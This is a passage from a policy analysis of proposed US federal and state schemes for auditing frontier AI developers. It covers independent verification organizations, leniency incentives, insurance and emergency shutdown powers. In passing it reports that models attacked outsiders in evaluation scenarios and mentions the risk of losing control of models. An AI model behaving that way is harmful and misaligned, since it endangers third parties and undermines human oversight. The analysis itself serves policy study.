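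Before Britain settles the argument about a regulator, Parliament could require the technology secretary to reply publicly within a fixed time when UK AISI reports a serious danger and recommends a remedy. The minister could still decide to do nothing, but would have to give a reason.

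## The Great American AI Act draft: private verifiers licensed by government

On 4 June 2026 two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed the Great American AI Act in a discussion draft. It would have CAISI license independent verification organizations (IVOs) and require every large developer to hire one. The United States would then get much of the technical knowledge needed to judge frontier models from private organisations, whereas Australia and Britain both look to a government institute for it.

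### Regulatory markets

The draft adapts the idea of "regulatory markets", which Gillian Hadfield, now at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out in a 2023 paper. In their scheme, a government decides what outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators, which devise their own methods of achieving them. Developers must buy oversight from one of these regulators but can choose which, so the regulators have a reason to find cheaper and better methods. The government monitors the results and revokes the licence of a regulator whose clients miss the targets.

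Self-driving cars would suit such a scheme. A government could set a maximum number of serious crashes per million kilometres. One private regulator might inspect carmakers' software while another relied on test drives. After a year or two, the government could compare the crash rates of the two regulators' clients, without needing to know which method was better in theory.

Supporters think this solves a problem of knowledge. As LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* summarises their case, legislators and agencies understand frontier systems less well than the companies that build them, and rules fixed in advance go out of date. Private verifiers work closer to the technology, and competition gives them a reason to keep up. (LawAI, the Institute for Law and AI, rejects the current versions of the idea.)

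A nonprofit called Fathom turned a version of the idea into model legislation and now promotes it around the country. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argues that verification should be compulsory for catastrophic risks and voluntary for ordinary harms to people and property. Connecticut authorised a voluntary pilot with up to five IVOs in May 2026. Fathom also backed an IVO bill in California.

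### The draft of 4 June

According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the draft would have given CAISI a basis in statute, an authorised budget of $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029, and the right to charge fees to IVOs and large developers. It would also have let CAISI pay technical experts more than the normal civil service scale allows.

Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have had to publish a safety framework, follow it, and retain a licensed IVO. The IVO would have audited whether the company was following its framework and assessed whether the framework achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation".

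According to Trahan's office, the draft Act itself defined the outcome that IVOs had to apply, and the standards CAISI developed would have been voluntary. Fathom, however, describes CAISI as setting the safety outcomes. CAISI's main power over the criteria would have been choosing which IVOs to license. It could have revoked a licence if an IVO lost its independence, used obsolete methods or broke the rules.

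IVOs would have reported their audits to CAISI. Neither CAISI nor an IVO could have halted a model, but IVOs could have referred violations to the US attorney general and to any state attorney general who opted in. Those officials could then have asked a court for penalties or an injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it.

DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the House Democratic Commission on AI came out against the draft within hours. The White House was sceptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). For three years, the draft would also have blocked state laws aimed at the development of AI models.

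Obernolte and Trahan never introduced the draft as a bill. On 23 July they turned the part about frontier models into the FRONTIER Act, with two more sponsors from each party, as the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) announced. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

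### How the successor bill would license and use verifiers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would move licensing from CAISI to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the commerce secretary would appoint. It would also limit the IVO requirement to "very large" developers, which have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. Smaller frontier developers with at least $1 billion in such spending would need only a yearly audit against their own frameworks, by a third party that needs no licence.

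An applicant for an IVO licence must submit a plan that sets out its benchmarks, metrics and methods, how it will prescribe corrections and keep its methods current, and who will do the work. The Under Secretary can grant the licence only after finding that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that "every element" of the plan is adequate.

The licensed IVO gets access to the developer's unredacted records, staff and systems. It examines the developer's safety framework, governance and monitoring, and how the developer handles the risks it has found, including risks from models that only its own employees use. The IVO must report at least every six months. The Under Secretary can order extra assessments to reproduce a finding or follow up on an incident.

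If an IVO delivered a critical report on 1 March, the Under Secretary and the developer would receive it at the same time. By 15 March, the developer would have to tell the IVO how it planned to respond, and the IVO would have a week to judge whether that was enough. By the end of the month, the developer would have to send the Under Secretary its response with the IVO's opinion, and publish a redacted copy of the original report.

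Attorneys general could seek up to $1 million a day from a very large developer that hired no IVO, denied it access, missed a filing or misled the government. But the bill's list of punishable conduct does not include failing to reach acceptable mitigation or rejecting the IVO's advice, so a company could apparently reply that it would change nothing and not be penalized for the refusal itself. The government would know about the refusal, and the public would see part of the criticism. The gap might be smaller in practice, because the Under Secretary must write rules on when correction is mandatory and a company can be fined for breaking its own framework.

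The bill has separate rules for imminent danger. An IVO that finds an "imminent catastrophic risk" must refer it to the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary can then suspend or restrict the model with a provisional order of up to 45 days, followed by a renewable final order of up to 90 days. A company that disobeys faces penalties of up to $10 million a day. Fathom had praised the June draft for not giving government a unilateral veto, but the successor bill gives government something close to one in emergencies.

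The bill also makes these orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If it had been law in the summer of 2026, the Commerce Department could not have used export controls against Anthropic's models for that purpose, though it might have relied on another ground.

### What Anthropic, OpenAI and an advocacy group would do instead

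OpenAI published a blueprint for federal law on 2 June, two days before the discussion draft, and Anthropic published its own framework eight days later. Both companies want outsiders to examine frontier models, but they disagree about what should happen after a bad result.

OpenAI's blueprint would require CAISI to evaluate models before release. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, reviews the blueprint provision by provision and points out that CAISI could not block a deployment. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, so the requirement would weaken whenever CAISI was short of staff. Large developers would also hire an outside auditor each year to check their compliance, including with their own frameworks. In Fathom's reading, CAISI would set the method for these audits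 but not a limit on how much danger is allowed.

OpenAI writes in the blueprint that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules. Yet under its plan, companies would explain why their remaining risks are "appropriately managed", and the audits would mostly test whether they kept their promises. Khan adds that CAISI would develop its evaluation methods together with the companies it measures. This might help the government learn the science faster, but it would also give companies a say in what counts as dangerous.

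Anthropic's proposal would give the government more power. Khan compares it to the way the Federal Aviation Administration tests aircraft, because officials could block or reverse a deployment that fails. According to Fathom, CAISI would set the safety outcomes, and qualified independent evaluators would do the testing. Anthropic also proposes licensing and pooled funding for the evaluators, and safeguards to stop developers from seeking out lenient ones.

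Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, would go further and have government alone write the criteria. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes that a federal regulator set binding minimum standards for every developer's framework and raise them as safety science improves. The regulator could change the standards, but not in ways that reduce the public's margin of safety. Developers and verifiers could supply evidence but would not write the standards.

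ARI separates two judgements that an IVO would make together under the June draft. Private verifiers could eventually check whether a developer complies with its framework, but only the government could judge whether the framework is adequate, because that judgement shapes the next set of rules. Government examiners would do all the examining at first, since ARI sees no healthy market of verifiers today. Later, the government and a verifier chosen by the developer would examine each developer. Later still, two verifiers would do so, one chosen by the developer and one assigned by the government.

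| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic | OpenAI | ARI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the limits | Congress states a general outcome; IVOs propose tests and the Under Secretary approves them | CAISI | Developers, in their frameworks | A federal regulator |
| Who examines developers | Licensed IVOs | Qualified independent evaluators | CAISI before release, an auditor once a year | Government, with private verifiers added later |
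| Who chooses and pays a private verifier | The developer | Pooled funding, with limits on shopping | The developer | Developers pay into a public fund; in the last phase developer and government choose one verifier each |
| Who can stop a model | The commerce secretary, if the danger is imminent | Government | Not CAISI | Government for 72 hours, then a court must agree |

Khan questions all the plans that rely on private verifiers because there are only about five frontier laboratories, and government examiners could perhaps do the work faster and more independently than a new industry. If each laboratory needed two reports a year, the whole market would be about ten reports, which is very little business for competing verifiers. Fathom itself concedes that a competitive market fits voluntary verification "more naturally" than compulsory verification. ARI expects the government to need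 help eventually because of the volume of examinations, not because private firms know more.

### Whether verifiers would compete on leniency

Most critics of IVOs worry less about the size of the market than about who pays. Keller Scholl, an independent policy analyst, compares IVOs to the credit-rating agencies that helped cause the 2008 financial crisis. The argument in Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, comes down to four premises:

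1. Developers choose and pay the verifier that judges them.
2. Developers prefer a lenient verifier, and their customers do not push them towards a strict one.
3. A verifier can be lenient for years before anyone notices.
4. A strict verifier loses more in business than a lenient one eventually loses in penalties.

If all four are true, lenient verifiers will take the market from strict ones, even if everyone who works for them starts out honest.

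They were true of the rating agencies. Before 2008, banks bundled home loans into securities and paid an agency such as Moody's to rate them. Investors relied on the highest rating, AAA, as a sign that default was very unlikely. A bank that disliked one agency's rating could go to another. The official inquiry into the financial crisis found that Moody's gave its top rating to about 30 mortgage securities every working day in 2006, and later downgraded 83% of them. Standard & Poor's settled government claims over its ratings for almost $1.4 billion in 2015, and Moody's did so for $864 million in 2017, but both firms still dominate the business.

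More competition seems to have made credit ratings worse. The economists Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found in 2011 that as Fitch, the smallest of the three main agencies, gained market share, the other two agencies' corporate bond ratings rose and became less useful for predicting default. This finding should trouble advocates of regulatory markets, who expect competition to improve methods.

The FRONTIER Act lets a developer retain a licensed IVO "of its choice", as the Foundation for American Innovation puts it. The bill does not create a pooled fund to pay IVOs or require developers to rotate them. The Under Secretary must write rules on conflicts of interest and disclosure of funding, and could use them to restrict payments, but the bill does not require such restrictions.

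A developer loses money each week a model's release is delayed, so it has reason to prefer a quick and lenient assessment. Its customers may not push for a stricter one. Scholl compares AI with buildings, whose buyers usually want strict fire codes because they would lose the building in a fire. A business that uses an AI model to write software gets the benefit of the model, but most victims of a cyberattack by that model might never have bought anything from the developer. Some customers will still care about safety, and a developer might want a respected verifier to reassure them, but customers have little reason to pay to protect strangers.

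The self-driving example worked because crashes are frequent. The FRONTIER Act concerns single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. Suppose a lenient IVO has five clients, each with a 1% chance of causing such a catastrophe in a given year. The chance of five years without one is 0.99²⁵, or about 78%. If a strict IVO reduced each client's risk to 0.1%, the chance would be about 98%. The government would usually see no difference between the two IVOs until long after developers had chosen the lenient one.

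The government can also look for leniency in other ways, which weakens the comparison with rating agencies. A 2006 law barred American regulators from regulating the agencies' rating methods, whereas the FRONTIER Act would require the Under Secretary to approve an IVO's methods in advance and revoke its licence if they became obsolete. Officials could also order another assessment and compare the results. These powers would help a great deal if the government had people able to spot a weak test. An agency that relied on IVOs because it lacked such people might miss the same mistakes both when approving the methods and when comparing the results.

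Losing its licence would end an IVO's business, a far harsher penalty than Moody's paid. But officials may hesitate to revoke a licence, because the bill requires very large developers to have an IVO. If only two or three IVOs were licensed, revoking one licence could leave some developers without a verifier. Scholl observes that governments have protected the big accounting firms from collapse for fear of leaving too few of them.

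Private lawsuits would do very little to hold IVOs accountable. The bill makes them immune from claims over a catastrophe, except for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. An IVO that was merely careless would owe nothing. Some protection may be needed to attract firms to the market, since no small firm could pay for a billion-dollar disaster. ARI accepts limited protection while government examiners repeat the IVOs' work, but would remove it once the public depends on the private examination.

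### Pooled fees, caps and assigned verifiers

Other proposals contain safeguards that the bill lacks. Under ARI's plan, developers would pay fees into a fund that the regulator would use to pay verifiers, so a developer could not withhold money after a bad report. Verifiers would still have an incentive to be lenient if developers chose them, because the fund would pay whichever verifier the developer picked.

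ARI would also cap the share of revenue a verifier can earn from one developer. A cap is awkward because there are so few developers. If five developers paid equal fees, a 20% cap would require every verifier to work for all five. A 50% cap would let a verifier operate with only two clients, but losing either would cost it half its income.

Regular rotation would help because a verifier scheduled to leave a developer has less to gain from pleasing it. But the verifier may still want that developer to hire it again later, and other developers may avoid a verifier they have heard is difficult.

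A ban on shopping for verifiers has to cover consultations before hiring as well as switches after a bad verdict. Banks could consult several rating agencies before paying for a rating, so the public never saw the less favorable opinions. The FRONTIER Act addresses part of this problem by requiring every formal report to go to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. A developer could still ask three IVOs how they would approach its model before hiring one. To prevent that, the government would have to limit such conversations or require developers to disclose them.

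A verifier assigned by the government has little reason to be lenient, because its verdict can't win or lose it a client. An experiment with pollution auditors in India supports this. In 2010 the Senate voted for a similar system, in which a board would assign credit rating agencies to new securities, but the final law only required a study of the idea.

Scholl objects that random assignment removes the competition that was supposed to make verifiers innovate. That is true if every verifier gets the same work however well it performs. But the government could give more assignments to verifiers that find real flaws. It could, for example, have them test a model that officials know has a dangerous weakness. Verifiers would then compete to find problems rather than to please clients, but the government would need to know enough to judge the contest.

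ARI's last phase is another way to keep some choice. A developer would choose one verifier for each type of risk, the government would assign another, and a marked difference between their findings would trigger a review. If the chosen verifier found a 1% rate of unrequested attacks and the assigned verifier found 8%, officials could ask for both sets of transcripts. Using two verifiers would double much of the cost, but it would reveal leniency years before a catastrophe did, unless both had the same blind spot.

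### Compulsory insurance

LawAI proposes changing who bears the loss by having developers carry liability insurance. A developer would still choose and pay its insurer, but an insurer that underestimated the danger would have to pay from its own capital when harm occurred. Insurers could charge careless developers more, demand safeguards or refuse cover.

This answers the credit-rating objection better than licensing alone, because an insurer loses money if it is too lenient. But the arrangement depends on liability and on the size of the policy. If courts could not hold a developer responsible for what its model did, the insurer would have nothing to pay and no reason to investigate.

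Suppose a model has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage, and the developer must carry $1 billion of insurance. The expected loss to society is $1 billion a year, but the insurer expects to lose only $10 million. A safeguard that costs $50 million a year and halves the chance of damage would save society an average of $500 million a year, ten times its cost. But the insurer would save only $5 million a year, so it would not offer a discount large enough to pay for the safeguard.

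A larger policy would bring the insurer's interest closer to the public's, but insurers may not sell one. When Congress required nuclear power companies to carry insurance in 1957, private insurers offered only $60 million of coverage per reactor. Congress promised another $500 million of public money and capped liability at the total. AI insurers would have even less experience to draw on, and one flaw in a widely used model could produce claims from thousands of places at once.

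Insurance also prices danger without necessarily limiting it. A rich developer could buy expensive cover and release a model that most people would consider too dangerous. For ordinary damage, such as a model deleting a customer's records, insurers have enough claims to learn from and could do much of what Fathom wants from voluntary verification. For catastrophes, compulsory cover seems more useful as a supplement. Insurers could hire the IVOs, for example, because they want accurate verdicts and have reason to drop a verifier that is too lenient.

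### Who translates the outcome into tests

All these safeguards are meant to keep the verifier honest. An honest verifier still needs a standard to apply, and the outcome the FRONTIER Act requires is very general. Under the Act, mitigation is acceptable if it ensures that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each.

A model might bring its users $20 billion of benefits a year but have a 10% annual chance of causing a $100 billion disaster, which is an expected damage of $10 billion a year. An IVO that compared the two averages would find the mitigation acceptable, since the benefits are twice as large. Another IVO might count only the benefits that a safer rival model could not provide, and if those came to $2 billion, the same model would fail. A third might consider a 10% chance of disaster unacceptable whatever the benefits. The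 bill's outcome standard is not an auditable criterion, because the bill does not specify which method is right and competent verifiers with the same evidence could reach opposite verdicts.

Fathom prefers outcome standards because they define what "safe enough" means, not only how to measure it. A numerical limit would define it, but the bill's definition leaves most of what "safe enough" means open. How to measure safety is also unsettled. Khan notes there are no agreed methods for evaluating loss of control, and the Center for Democracy and Technology finds little agreement even about what the key risks are and how they might arise.

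Under the bill, the IVOs would write most of the auditable criteria in their licence applications. One might propose the hypothetical test of 300 simulated scenarios and allow attacks on outsiders in at most 3% of runs. Another might propose different scenarios and a limit of 10%. The Under Secretary could find both plans adequate. A developer whose model attacked outsiders in 5% of runs would then have an obvious reason to hire the second IVO, and the model would pass. Verifiers could therefore compete on leniency through their criteria, without anyone cheating.

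The public might not be able to follow this competition. The bill requires IVOs to describe their methods in each report, but the public version can omit details that would endanger security or reveal trade secrets. The bill does not require anyone to publish the plans that the Under Secretary approves, which would contain many of the limits that determine whether a dangerous model needs more safeguards.

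The Under Secretary could take this power back through the minimum rules that the bill requires, after public comment, for developers' frameworks and IVO assessments. Those rules could set one limit and one reference test for each danger, and IVOs could still compete by finding problems that the reference test missed. But the office would have only 180 days after enactment to write its first rules, and developers and prospective IVOs would be best able to propose tests. If the office adopted general wording to meet the deadline, IVOs would have most of the power over the criteria, and developers would have power over IVOs because they choose among them.

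More detailed rules would give the power to the Under Secretary, whom the commerce secretary appoints. The bill does not require Senate confirmation or protect the Under Secretary from dismissal, so the president's priorities could easily affect the limits. The commerce secretary alone would also decide on emergency orders, after consulting the Under Secretary. Developers could challenge a final order in court, but the bill gives the public no comparable way to challenge a decision to do nothing.

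ARI's division of the work would reduce the verifiers' power. A private verifier could check whether a system meets a published limit of 3%, but could never decide whether 3% is adequate, even if a large and competent market of verifiers developed. The government would then need its own experts to set and defend the limits, and supporters of regulatory markets doubt that it can hire enough of them or keep their knowledge current.

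## California, Illinois and New York: state laws on auditors and standards

Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 813, California's law on independent verification organizations, on 9 September 2026, while the FRONTIER Act was still pending in Congress. He signed it together with Assembly Bill 1405, which regulates anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, California is the first state to regulate who may conduct such audits. But neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor or sets a limit that a model must meet. An earlier draft of SB 813 would have had a state commission write standards for AI systems.

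### How SB 813 moved the power to set criteria

SB 813 started in 2025 as a bill on how long occupational therapists must keep client records. Its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, replaced that text with a proposal for a version of regulatory markets, sponsored by Fathom. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the successive drafts.

Under the 2025 drafts, California's Attorney General would have designated private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for renewable three-year terms. Each applicant would have had to submit a plan for limiting dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and models that escape their developer's control. A designated organization could then have certified AI models and decertified any that failed its requirements. A later amendment would have required the Attorney General to write minimum requirements for the plans, but the private organizations would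 still have written the criteria for models.

At first, the certificate would have given developers a defence to liability in lawsuits over harm. McNerney then weakened this to a presumption that the developer had exercised reasonable care, which a victim could rebut. If a certified model wiped a hospital's records, for example, the hospital could still have won by showing that the developer had ignored reports of the same fault. Even so, the developers most likely to be sued would have benefited most from the certificate, which would have given them good reason to look for the most lenient certifier.

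In January 2026 McNerney dropped the presumption. The Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) describes the new version, in which a California AI Standards and Safety Commission would designate IVOs. Each IVO would carry out the risk-reduction plan it had submitted with its application. The amendment changed who chose the private bodies but left them most of the power over the criteria.

By June the bill gave the commission a much bigger job. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) explains that the commission would have published a minimum compliance standard, setting out what an AI system needed to comply with state law, and an advanced safety standard for systems that went well beyond this. The commission would have reviewed both at least once a year, and independent experts could have submitted advanced standards for it to consider.

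The governor would have appointed five of the seven commissioners: one from a larger AI business, one from a smaller one, an academic who studies AI safety, a representative of civil society and a representative of workers. The Attorney General and the president of the state accountancy board, or people they chose, would have filled the other two seats. In writing the advanced standards, the commission would have needed criteria for whether a system's risk was "appropriate", given its uses, the people it affected, and the likelihood and severity of harm. The EU Code leaves that judgement initially to the developer, and the FRONTIER Act leaves much of it to IVOs.

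The commission might still have written vague standards. Only one member had to be an AI safety researcher, and a developer would not have been liable merely because its system failed a standard. But the standards would have been public and the same for every auditor, so a developer could not have obtained a less demanding standard by hiring a different auditor.

Legislators removed the commission before they passed the bill. They gave its remaining duties to the Government Operations Agency, whose secretary answers to the governor.

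| Version of SB 813 | Who approves the private bodies | Who writes criteria for AI systems | What an assessment does for the developer in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 drafts | The Attorney General | The private bodies | Gives a defence to liability, later only a presumption of reasonable care |
| January 2026 | A state commission | Mainly the IVOs, in their plans | Gives no special protection |
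| June 2026 | The commission sets the conditions, an agency designates | The commission | Gives no special protection |
| Enacted, September 2026 | The Government Operations Agency | IVOs propose metrics and methods; nobody has to set limits | Counts as relevant evidence |

### What the enacted text leaves to the verifier

SB 813, now Chapter 179 of the Statutes of 2026, defines an IVO partly by its expertise in "identifying the metrics and methodologies that form the basis for" an assessment. An applicant must list the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use. By 1 January 2028, the agency must develop requirements for applications, criteria for choosing IVOs, and procedures for suspending them or ending their designation.

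The agency's criteria therefore cover the verifier's expertise, conflicts of interest and independence from the company it assesses. The agency could reject an applicant whose methods were plainly incompetent, but the law does not require it to decide how often a model may attack outsiders. The FRONTIER Act would at least require a federal official to find every element of an IVO's plan adequate.

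The agency must also convene working groups to help it identify standards and develop criteria. The groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and the agency must report their findings to the Legislature. A group could recommend a numerical limit and a test for it, and the agency could then favour IVOs that used them. But no one is required to produce such a limit, and the engineers in the groups will work for companies that would have to meet it.

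A late change narrowed what auditors do. An earlier draft defined a covered audit as one that assesses whether an AI system meets minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. The enacted definition refers to the "internal controls, processes, or systems" needed to comply with state law. If a developer requires a second engineer to approve any test that gives an agent internet access, for example, an auditor can check the approvals but does not have to judge whether the agent is safe enough to connect. These narrower audits could start sooner, because state law contained few safety requirements precise enough for the earlier kind, but a developer could pass one with a dangerous model.

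The law allows IVOs to charge the companies they assess reasonable market rates, as long as payment does not depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for a favourable report, but an IVO can still lose next year's contract if it writes an unfavourable one. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, as Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports.

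Developers still have some reason to hire an IVO voluntarily. If someone sues over harm, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This is a better incentive than the old presumption, because a court can consider how demanding the standard was when weighing the audit. IVOs must send the agency and the Legislature a yearly summary of their standards and methods, although they may redact trade secrets and security details.

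### The registry of auditors

AB 1405 applies to a broader group than SB 813. From 1 January 2029, anyone who offers, sells or conducts a covered AI audit in California must register with the Government Operations Agency. IVO designation is a voluntary second tier for auditors who want the state to recognise their expertise in assessing risk. On 18 September Newsom ordered the agency to meet some deadlines in the two laws about a year early.

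To register, an auditor lists the state laws it audits against and any accreditations it holds. It also submits a standard operating procedure that refers to applicable standards, such as those from NIST or the International Organization for Standardization. It must keep its audit reports and supporting documents for at least ten years.

The independence rules, which Mondaq describes as rigorous, bar an auditor from taking on a company if a financial, employment or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair the auditor's objectivity. Auditors also may not evaluate their own earlier work, or assign anyone who had material responsibility at the company for the subject of the audit in the previous 12 months. An engineer who ran a developer's agent tests until March 2029 therefore could not audit those tests for a new employer until March 2030.

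People also move from auditors to the companies they audit. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), which analyses an early draft of the bill, describes a ban on taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it. Mondaq doesn't mention such a ban among the enacted independence rules. A ban would be useful because a junior evaluator who hopes to join OpenAI has a personal reason to judge it leniently, even if the evaluator's firm has none.

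CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* quotes Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, as arguing that the industry can't be left to "grade its own homework". The registry will help establish who audits it instead. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group that opposed the 2025 draft, objected to compulsory audits on the grounds that AI auditing lacked comprehensive standards for how to conduct one. It was right that these standards were missing. Two registered auditors with no conflicts of interest could still reach opposite verdicts if each chose its own method.

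### Audits against the developer's own framework

In California, a frontier auditor would mainly apply the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53). It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer decides that a model is capable of causing a catastrophe, using thresholds the developer chooses, and what the developer does in response. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed this requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

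Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, requires frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. The law also covers the auditor's access and the retention and publication of the results, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* by the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that commented on the bill. Developers must publish a framework, update it each year, and report on new or substantially changed models before deploying them.

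Transparency Coalition describes the Illinois auditor's task as verifying safety protocols and legal compliance, and mentions no tests or risk limits written by the state. The auditor therefore appears to work mostly from the developer's own framework. The law sets some criteria itself, such as whether the developer published a report before deployment, but these are procedural.

Such an audit can still catch serious failures. Suppose a framework promises new cyberattack tests whenever a model becomes substantially more capable, and the developer skips them to meet a launch date. Outsiders couldn't tell from the published framework, but an auditor with access to the test logs could prove it, and two auditors would probably reach the same conclusion. A developer that expects an audit also has less reason to make promises it doesn't intend to keep.

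But a compulsory audit of this kind may encourage vaguer promises, much as audits under the White House accord would reward undemanding ones. If a company promises to investigate suspicious transcripts "promptly" instead of "within 24 hours", it will probably pass the audit without investigating any faster. An auditor could discourage this by publishing a list of promises that were too vague to check. Illinois could also compare each year's framework with the previous year's and ask the developer to justify every commitment it loosened.

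Anthropic's proposal for federal law would let evaluators go further. As quoted in the Assembly committee's analysis of SB 813, it would require an evaluator to publish a review of the developer's latest risk report, discussing the report's rigour and stating whether the evaluator disagreed with the developer's overall assessment of the risk. This could expose a lax threshold that a compliance audit would accept. But without an official limit, the review would be an expert opinion, which the developer could answer with another expert's opinion.

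From January 2027, New York will require large developers to publish and follow a framework and to report safety incidents within 72 hours, but it won't require an outside auditor. An early version of its Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, included annual independent audits, but legislators dropped them before passing the bill in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's SB 53. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

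In New York, then, an official would have to discover that a developer had broken its own framework. The Department of Financial Services has long examined banks and insurers, but that experience won't help it decide whether a cyberattack test was any good. Virginia may instead license private auditors. Its legislators have asked a state commission to recommend a law for doing so, and Transparency Coalition expects them to consider a bill in early 2027.

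### What California's November report would change

Newsom's order of 18 September also convened experts to recommend changes to California's AI safety laws. The resulting 85-page report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November. The Government Operations Agency prepared it in consultation with the state's emergency services office and four outside experts, including Gillian Hadfield, who helped develop the theory of regulatory markets. The Los Angeles Times article *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* reports that Newsom presented the report in Washington as a template for federal regulation.

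The report is much clearer than SB 813 about who writes the criteria. "The state, not companies themselves, should set baseline standards", according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Large developers would have to meet these standards for safety, security and transparency throughout training, development and deployment. Licensed IVOs would turn the standards into test procedures, assess developers continuously and give state regulators their unredacted findings (UA.News, *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*).

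This is close to Hadfield's original idea. But whoever designs the test can change what a standard means in practice. Adding one sentence about scope cut GPT-6 Astra's attack rate in UK AISI's most provocative scenarios from 52% to 8%. If California capped the observed rate at 10%, the model would pass only if the IVO included that sentence in its test.

The state would therefore need to approve the test conditions as well as the limit, at least for the most serious dangers. Unredacted findings would help by letting regulators compare two IVOs' transcripts and see where their procedures differed. If officials only set general standards and accepted whatever procedures the IVOs proposed, the IVOs would write most of the auditable criteria, as they would under the FRONTIER Act.

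Rob Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, emphasizes that developers would have to prove they met the standards. If one couldn't, a court could bar it from developing its models further until it did. This would matter most when a test was inconclusive, as Apollo Research's tests of Astra were, because the developer would then have to find better evidence. That protects the public, but if no available test can provide the evidence, a court would have to choose between stopping the model and accepting less proof than the standard demands.

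Wiblin also notes that the report approves of draft standards by a group called Guidelight AI Standards. Adopting outside drafts would save time, and California also intends to refer to national and international standards. Officials would still have to defend any limit they adopted as their own choice, since voters can't hold a private group responsible for it.

| | California law at the end of November 2026 | Recommended in the report |
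|---|---|---|
| Safety limits | Developers set their own, in frameworks | The state sets baseline standards |
| Test procedures | IVOs propose them when they apply | Licensed IVOs derive them from the state's standards |
| Outside assessment | Voluntary | Compulsory and continuous for large developers |
| Choice of assessor | The developer | The state should consider assigning one |
| Findings | The law does not send full audit findings to regulators | Regulators receive them unredacted |
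| Deadline for most reports of critical incidents | 15 days | 48 hours |
| Emergency shutdown | No specific power over AI models | State officials can order one, subject to court review |

Officials could use the shutdown power when they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control of a model. They would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and the developer could ask a court to suspend the order. The emergency services office would investigate after each shutdown and update its safety guidance, so it would sometimes have to decide whether its own guidance had contributed to the emergency.

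The report would also let the state cap the share of computing power that a company devotes to AI research done by AI systems. The cap would be easy to express as a number, but an auditor could apply it only if the law defined AI research. Otherwise, a company could halve its reported share by calling half of this work "product testing".

Nothing in the report has legal force until the Legislature acts. Legislators could propose new bills from 7 December, when they were due back in Sacramento. The incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, promised to move quickly, but Wiblin points out that Becerra mentioned standards, verification, incident reporting and shutdown authority, but not the cap on AI research. An ordinary law passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028. An urgency law would take effect on signing but needs two-thirds of both houses. Becerra could instead call a special session,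 where a law would need only a simple majority and would take effect about three months after the session ended.

### Assigned auditors and the experiment in Gujarat

Bauer-Kahan has drawn attention to the contracts between evaluators and the companies they judge, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). The November report suggests that state officials consider assigning evaluations to auditors instead of letting developers choose their own auditors. The best evidence for this idea is a field experiment on industrial pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat, which the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published in 2013.

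Starting in 1996, Gujarat required its more polluting plants to hire an outside auditor each year to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. The scheme had several of the safeguards that Americans now propose for AI. Auditors needed official certification, could do only a limited number of audits a year, and could not keep the same client indefinitely. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

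The researchers worked with the regulator in 2009 and 2010 on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly selected 233 of them for a new system and left the rest under the old one. Under the new system, the researchers randomly assigned each plant an auditor instead of letting the plant choose. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover proper measurements and a modest profit. Engineers from independent technical colleges then repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements, a procedure known as back-checking. In the second year, the auditor's pay also depended on how closely its readings matched the back-checks.

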